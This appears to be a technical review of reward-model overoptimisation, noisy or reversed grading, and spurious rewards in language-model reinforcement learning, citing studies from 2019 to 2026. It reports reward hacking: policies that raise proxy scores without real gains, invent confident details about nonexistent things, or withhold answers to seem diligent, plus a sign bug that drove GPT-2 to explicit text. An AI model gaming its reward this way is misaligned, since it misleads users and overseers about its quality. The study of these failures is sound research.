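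The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The form for reinforcement learning is less secure, because they found it by trying several formulas and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning form also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, but a curve of the best-of-n form fitted about as well.

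Most of Gao and colleagues' training runs had no KL penalty. With one, the policy settled closer to the starting model, so the gold score levelled off sooner. At any given distance from the starting model, however, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, so the proxy overstated the policy's quality even more. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

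### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same spread, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. With larger errors it rises less, but it never falls. For it to fall, some errors must be linked to the quality of the answer or be more extreme than a normal distribution would produce. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the comparisons, such as the very long ones.

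Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on unfamiliar answers. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward can therefore be pictured as a direction in the space of possible frequencies. Two rewards with an angle of 0° between them rank all policies the same way.

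As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But an agent can't take every action more often. Once it reaches a limit on how often it can take some actions, it can only move along that limit, which may lower the true reward.

This gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, it may be moving at an angle as large as φ + θ to the true reward, which can start to fall once that sum exceeds 90°. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the sum exceeds 90° when this gain drops below sin θ times its highest possible value. The designers can measure the gain without knowing the true reward.

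The recommender system from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model illustrates the rule. Its proxy counts two of four equally important features, so it is at a 45° angle to the true reward, and sin 45° is about 0.71. The system's gain starts at 0.99 of the maximum and falls to 0.71 when all four features reach 5, where the true reward peaks at 20. If the designers had estimated the angle at 60°, they would have stopped a little early, with a true reward of 19.3, while an estimate of 20° would have led them to stop too late, at 18.1.

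Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always cause a decline, but this percentage can't be used to predict how often real reward models will fail, because they are not random. Stopping training by the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule assumes the worst true reward within the angle, and the actual one often conflicts less with the proxy.

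The rule is hard to apply to a language model because designers would have to estimate frequencies over an enormous number of possible texts and find a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than they assumed, the policy can end up as bad as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle using expert judgements. A team that can get such judgements could also use them to score the policy directly during training and stop when its answers get worse.

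### When a KL penalty can't hold the policy back

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate how well a KL penalty contains reward errors. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the error alone multiplies that answer's weight before rescaling by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by 148 when λ is 0.2. Weakening the penalty therefore amplifies errors very quickly, though it amplifies deserved rewards in the same way.

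*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a strong KL penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. The policy can then very occasionally give an answer that the reward model vastly overrates, and behave as before the rest of the time. This greatly raises its average reward but hardly changes its KL distance from the original policy.

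For example, a policy that gives an answer worth 1,000 points 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10. If the starting model gives such an answer with probability 1 in a billion (1/1,000³), this change adds only about 0.15 to the KL distance. With an answer worth a million points, the policy gets the same gain by giving it once in 100,000 attempts. If the starting probability again falls with the cube of the score, the KL distance is about 0.0003. The penalty almost disappears while the reward stays high, and the answers are no better than before.

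This trick doesn't work with *light-tailed* errors. If the starting probability of a score t is e^−t, raising the score by 10 adds about 10 to the KL distance, however high the score already is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They then examined two openly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting policy and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search could not cover every possible text, but they found nothing like the catastrophic failure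 the theorem describes.

Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for Gao and colleagues' curves. Most of those runs had no KL penalty that could fail, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors there probably depended on the quality of the answers. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a high reward exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that an upper limit on the reward rules out the heavy-tail problem. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 has such a limit, though it can still reward the wrong answers.

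### What newer experiments confirm and change

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 repeat parts of the 2022 experiment with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues varied the number from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score rose in line with the square root of the number's logarithm. This square root rises only from 2.8 to 3.6 between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons, so each further improvement takes many more comparisons. Their theory also implies that the KL distance a policy can safely move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

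In one set of tests, Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels. The same formula still fitted well, as one would expect if random errors mainly slow learning. But they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and didn't train a policy, so they didn't test the curve for reinforcement learning.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a KL penalty. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, yet the gold score levelled off and barely fell. They attribute this to the KL penalty, but the evidence is weak. In a single run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, within the range of 0 to 0.10 reported for the main runs. The plateau also fits the older finding that a penalty works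 like early stopping, since a policy that settles near the peak never reaches the steep part of the decline.

The average stayed steady while behaviour changed greatly. One proxy, built on the Qwen model, gave higher scores to confident details. When asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, the policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other proxy, built on Llama, gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent. Policies trained on it often explained how to look up an answer without giving one, and they left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

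Both proxies also gave about the same reward to answers that repeated a user's mistake as to answers that didn't, so this fault hardly grew during training. A reward model that fails to penalise a fault is therefore less dangerous than one that rewards it.

More data reduced the problem in this study too. When the researchers used the proxies to pick the best of 64 answers, the share of the gain in proxy score that reflected no real improvement fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000. They also tried replacing the proxy score with the gold score for a random fifth of the training answers and penalising those that the proxy had overrated. Other language models, comparing answers in pairs, then picked the trained policy's answer over the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 67% without these checks. Penalising length, or using the lower of two proxies' scores, lowered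 the figure to about 60%.

Combining reward models can help only if they make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. Methods that guard against the worst case can also be too cautious. In a benchmark from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method of this kind reached a lower peak gold score than plain PPO.

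Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns about the answers the policy now gives. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Later work that Wang and colleagues cite found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimisation, but by less each time.

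The rise and fall seen in 2022 is therefore common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible shapes, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. There is also no single KL distance that is safe for all models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained without a KL penalty, moved similar distances from their starting models, but only the 2.8-billion-parameter policy showed severe overoptimisation.

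## Reversed rewards and random grading errors

Ziegler and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive, happy tone. They told the people comparing the continuations to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was positive. Then a bug in a change to the training code reversed the sign of the reward. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

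The reversed reward explains why the text was bad, but not why it was fluent. According to the paper, reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The intended reward was the reward model's score minus that penalty, r − β log(π / ρ). If a bug reverses this sum as a whole, the result is −r + β log(π / ρ). The penalty becomes a bonus, and the policy can earn it by writing text that the starting model would almost never produce. The paper doesn't print the faulty code, but its account fits a double reversal, in which one minus sign changed the penalty and another changed the whole sum:

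−(r + β log(π / ρ)) = −r − β log(π / ρ)

The two changes cancel out in the penalty but not in the score, so training still kept the policy close to ordinary English while rewarding the lowest scores.

Without the KL penalty, GPT-2 lost its fluency even when the reward had the right sign. One run that used an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With the intended penalty, the best policy weights each text's starting probability by e^(r/β). After the bug, the weight was e^(−r/β), which favours text, such as sexually explicit prose, that the starting model could plausibly produce and that the reward model scores very low.

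The reward model worked as intended, and a more accurate one would have helped the policy find worse text. OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller who saw the explicit text stop the training run.

### How many wrong grades reverse the direction

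The bug in the GPT-2 code reversed every reward. A grader that marks answers right or wrong usually makes mistakes on only some of them. Let a be the share of wrong answers it rewards (its false-positive rate) and b the share of correct answers it rejects (its false-negative rate). Statisticians combine the two rates into *Youden's index*:

J = 1 − a − b

An error-free grader has a J of 1, a grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and a completely reversed grader has a J of −1.

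If the errors are random, J also gives the strength of the learning signal. A correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. If a share c of the policy's answers are correct, its average reward is a + Jc. Subtracting this average gives the advantages:

correct answer: (1 − b) − (a + Jc) = J(1 − c)

wrong answer: a − (a + Jc) = −Jc

With an error-free grader they would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J. This is why, in the example with three answers, flipping 20% of the grades shrank every push to 0.6 of its former size. The average push keeps its direction as long as J is positive.

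A grader's accuracy doesn't determine J. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a grader that rejects everything is 80% accurate, but its J is 0 and the policy can learn nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

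GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers is J/σ. If 20% of answers are correct, randomly flipping 20% of the grades raises σ from 0.40 to 0.47. The gap then falls to about 51% of its error-free size, instead of the 60% it would be if σ stayed the same.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when training repeats such updates many times. In the simplest version of their theory, the policy gives either a good or a bad answer to a question. If p is the probability of a bad answer and η the learning rate, then

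dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, bad answers become rarer and eventually almost disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, though the policy can still drift by chance. If J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point as training with an error-free one, and they conclude that this affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

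Under the formula, a policy can't learn to solve a problem it never solves by chance, even with a perfect grader, because p is then 1 and the last factor is zero. With a perfect grader, the policy learns fastest when it gets about half its answers right.

J can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader tested outside reinforcement learning that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If such a grader also rejected a fifth of the correct answers, its J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and training that had begun in the right direction would reverse.

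### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs. The 10,239 training problems came with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output. They treated the test results as correct, then changed them at random at chosen rates. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt.

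| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. In both settings with a J of 0.3, the policy still improved, although the grader rejected most correct answers in one and accepted most wrong answers in the other. The runs stopped while their accuracies were still far apart, so the experiment doesn't establish that all policies trained with a positive J would end up equally good, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

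The policy also collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than the theory suggests. A J that close to zero should produce slow unlearning, yet the policy lost almost all its ability in the time a policy trained with an error-free grader took to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy's answers grew until they hit the length limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and may have lowered J further.

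At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their formula for the late stage of training, but the formula suggests that false negatives should do more harm. It has the share of bad answers eventually falling as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them, where t is training time.

The early stage of training offers a better explanation. Suppose the policy solves every problem 12.8% of the time. The grader that makes only false negatives then rewards about 4% of the answers, so σ is 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.56. The grader that makes only false positives rewards 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. With only eight answers per problem, the difference is smaller, about 25%, because the first grader rewards no answers in most groups. By the same formula, the false-positive grader has the larger gap once the policy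 gets more than half its answers right. The result is therefore weak support for a general rule that false positives do more harm, at least when the errors are random.

### How much noise a policy can tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a policy could learn from very unreliable grades. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, using PPO without a KL penalty, and reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the problems. When they did this for 40% of the problems, the policy's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed.

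In that setting J is 0.2, since both error rates are 40%. Training pushes the policy the right way on 60% of the questions and the wrong way on the other 40%, which leaves a fifth of the original signal. When both error rates are 50%, J is 0 and no signal is left, and the policy did not learn. Lv and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the theory predicts a failure to learn in this case.

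Lv and colleagues suggest that rewarding a wrong answer does little damage because the answer may still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they rewarded the policy for using phrases such as "we know that", whether or not its answer was correct. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the policy kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for a final answer. The positive J is enough to explain why the policy learned at all with 40% of the rewards reversed, but a J of 0.2 does not predict that it would learn so quickly. Useful reasoning in wrong answers might help explain the speed.

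They also varied the accuracy of a reward model for open-ended questions. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model was only slightly better than one trained with a 75% accurate model. Its win rate against that policy was 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against a policy trained with a 65% accurate model, the gap was 25 points. The less accurate reward models also gave scores that varied less, so accuracy may not be the only cause of these differences.

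Gupta and Joshi note, however, that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse at J = 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. The theory describes the average update, but a real run estimates that average from a few answers per question. A model that seldom reasons well may produce too few useful comparisons for a weak signal to stand out. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

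Errors in individual grades can also do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group of grades. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected individual errors to have little effect on the final result. In coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi survey, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, while reversing 10% of individual grades lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and the grader reverses the whole group, all eight still receive the same reward, so their advantages stay at zero. If it reverses a single grade, one wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.6.

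### When the answer key contains the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random reversals poorly imitate the errors in real training data. A rule-based grader with a wrong answer in its key makes the same mistake every time that question comes up.

Zhu and Kang started from a set of maths questions in which another research team had replaced the correct answers with wrong ones produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a different way of writing the same answer. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each question, then used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find supposedly wrong answers that matched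 a valid one. Removing those questions cut the set by 16.4%, leaving 12,769. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. With wrong answers, it did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. Given several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

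Such labels are harmful because they can reinforce the model's most common mistake. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model answers 12 in 30% of its attempts, 15 in 50% and something else in the rest. If the answer key lists 15, the average reward is 0.5. The push on 12 is then 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15, and the push on 15 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25. Zhu and Kang saw signs of this effect in their runs, where the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones and the policy's answers became less varied.

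On every question with a wrong label, the grader rejects all the correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. Applying the theory to each question separately would predict a collapse when all the labels are wrong, but the policy still did slightly better than the untrained model on its first attempt. Updates for all the questions change the same weights, and each question has a different wrong answer. The rewarded responses have mainly their format in common, which may be why the policy performed so much like the one trained on format alone.

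Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as labels, and accuracy fell to 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. Almost no answer matches a random number, so J is close to 0 and the theory predicts only drift. But when one of the 16 answers in a group does match by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of almost 4. These occasional large updates towards arbitrary answers may be enough to damage the policy.

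Human mistakes in the training data also lowered accuracy. BIRD, a training set for translating questions into database queries, is known to contain many wrong queries. Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 examples, 372 of which had errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

### How far the results conflict

The measured losses are more similar than the words "robust" and "destructive" suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of the rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 points with 50% wrong labels. The models and training methods differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. Lv and colleagues emphasise the gain from a starting score of 5%, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss relative to correct labels.

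Gupta and Joshi trace much of the remaining disagreement to the kind of noise. Random reversals are unrelated from one question to the next, while labels taken from the model's mistakes favour answers it already tends to give. The two experiments therefore fall on different sides of Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors. That distinction also explains why a grader's average accuracy can be misleading. In research that Gupta and Joshi survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

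Even if random errors only slow learning, they will lower a policy's score after a fixed number of updates. El Mansouri and colleagues, also covered by the survey, trained several models for a fixed number of passes through the data and found that random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Their setup also had a KL penalty and left out *ratio clipping*, the usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring the limit in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so some of the drop came from the setup.

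A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Without GRPO's normalisation, random errors reduce the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. With the same weighting as for GPT-2, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty therefore multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). If β is 0.2 and the starting model is right 20% of the time, that policy is right 97% of the time with an error-free grader, but only 53% of the time when J is 0.3. Further training won't raise the 53%, because the remaining reward signal is too weak to overcome the penalty. A completely reversed grader would lower the figure to 0.2%.

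Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance for GRPO. In their derivation, the KL penalty keeps a policy with a negative J from collapsing completely, but the policy still ends up worse than it started. Their claim that noise affects only the rate of learning therefore applies to training without a KL penalty, which is how both they and Lv and colleagues trained their models.

### Correcting for known error rates

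If engineers know a grader's two error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that the random errors cancel on average. The adjusted reward is

adjusted reward = (observed reward − a) / J

With both error rates at 20%, an observed 1 becomes about 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.33. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, as they would with an error-free grader. The method's weakness is that dividing by J magnifies the chance variation in the rewards along with the signal, by a factor of ten if J is 0.1.

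Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a *backward correction* and also propose a *forward correction*. The forward correction reweights the updates for accepted and rejected answers so that the average update points in the right direction, but it doesn't restore the update's full size. It needs only the false-negative rate. To estimate that rate during training, they had a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. GRPO's normalisation would undo either correction, so they apply the correction after normalising.

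Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on an answer's format. With real graders' errors, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise could also harm skills outside the training task. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, but it still failed on their wrong labels. If half the answer key is wrong, training needs to reverse its updates on only the wrongly labeled questions, and an error rate averaged over the whole set doesn't identify them. Four other modifications of GRPO, including changes to clipping and to the choice of training questions, did no better than the basic method at 50% noise. Among the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, checking the labels again was the only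 remedy that worked for wrong answer keys. They found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

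## Random rewards that raised maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards can raise a model's maths score. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. A policy should learn nothing from random rewards, and in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment it learned almost nothing.

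They call a reward *spurious* if it correlates weakly, negatively or not at all with the correct answer. The table compares several rewards on the same model.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

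Rewarding a wrong answer still conveys some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response needed a readable final answer to earn the reward. Random rewards convey no information about the response, yet the score also rose, after fluctuating at first, when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. Spurious rewards nearly always failed outside the Qwen family, and Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

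### Why a coin toss should give no direction

A grader that tosses a fair coin has a J of 0, so its rewards don't push the policy in any direction on average. The model's frequent correct answers don't explain the gain, because the grader rejects correct answers as often as it rewards them. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, it rewards about six correct answers and two wrong ones, and rejects about the same numbers of each. The policy can still drift by chance, but the reward doesn't steer it towards better answers.

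The drift made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote out the supposed results itself. Even so, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems.

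Shao and colleagues also made models begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. So Qwen, unlike Llama, had a useful habit that training could strengthen. This doesn't explain how random rewards could strengthen it.

### Clipping

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping limits how far these updates move the model by comparing the current probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 0.5 has a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6. Once it has risen to 0.6, the training program ignores rewards that would push it higher but still counts those that would push it back down. Below 0.4, the program does the reverse.

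For a token that started at 0.9, the range is 0.72 to 1.08. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit and never gets the one-sided push back down. It still gets the one-sided push up if it falls below 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to return the token that started at 0.5 to its original probability, but on average they push the one that started at 0.9 upward. This *clipping bias* makes likely behaviour more likely, whether or not it is correct.

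Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other set-ups they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers produced only one update and clipping never took effect. The model trained with clipping gained about 21 points and used code more often. None of the three set-ups without clipping reliably improved scores. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simple choice task with no language model, where GRPO came to favour the choices that were already likely and a plain policy gradient did not. With language models, simpler algorithms left scores flat under random rewards, but PPO and GRPO could raise or lower them considerably.

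The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation and add that the gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. Clipping bias would also explain the failures on Llama and OLMo if those models lacked a useful habit that was already likely. It doesn't explain some of the researchers' extra runs, in which the model improved greatly without clipping with some random seeds.

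### Answers the model had seen before

Language models learn from web text, which can include the questions and solutions of public tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this *contamination* by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

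Wu and colleagues accept that clipping strengthens likely tokens. They think the model was already likely to give the correct answers to MATH-500 because it had memorised them. They trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems of five or ten steps. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small improvements, which faded as the problems got longer. Reversed rewards made performance collapse.

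Unlike MATH-500, though, the new problems are bare calculations, often with long decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. On the ten-step problems, the model typically gave its tokens a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has little effect. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help everywhere, but not whether they failed here because the model hadn't seen the problems before or because it lacked confidence.

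Part of the gain may have been possible without training. Qwen's base model scored much lower when Wu and colleagues put the questions in its official chat format, which was not in its pretraining data. Training with spurious rewards largely restored the score it already achieved without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves alone.

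Later work on contamination is less convincing. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates network layers that seem to retrieve memorised answers, but it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes contamination instead of testing for it.

### The strength of the model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got the opposite result on clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that the correction is too small to guide learning.

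The ratio of 17 is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a different direction at each update, so its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a bias in a constant direction grows in proportion to that number. A bias 17 times smaller than the signal would therefore have an equal accumulated effect after about 17² = 289 updates, and the original runs lasted 300 steps. The correction may well be smaller than that or vary in direction, so this calculation doesn't show that clipping caused the improvement. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against that explanation.

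Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already strong at the task. They measure the damage by how much total advantage the correct answers lose, compared with an error-free grader. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the average loss is

c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. In line with this, a stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. This run had no clipping, and it broke down around step 150 when the updates became too large. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated with little improvement.

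But the formula gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are correct. In both cases, an error-free grader would give the correct answers a total advantage of 1.75, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it should rise.

The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and its teacher show signs of it on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers a better test because it includes two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, on which the models were strong but showed no contamination. The paper concludes that surprising gains from reinforcement learning depend on how well a model already handles the task and don't require contamination.

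### The same coin tosses on two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the model's strength from the quality of the answers it learned from. It used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model's developers had begun adding curated, task-focused text. The earlier version scored 2.5% on newly generated school arithmetic problems, and the later one scored 13.5%.

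The researchers then trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. With answers written by the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The number of correct answers can't explain the difference, because the rewards went to the same correct and wrong answers for both versions. Memorised solutions can't explain it either, because the problems were new, although the later version may have seen many similar ones.

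Results varied widely around these averages. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run went from 13.5% to 80%, so the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain over 80, so large random changes could raise the average even if they didn't favour correct answers. When each model wrote its own answers during training, random rewards changed the average score by between −11.8 and +26.8 points across twelve later versions, and only three gained more than 10 points.

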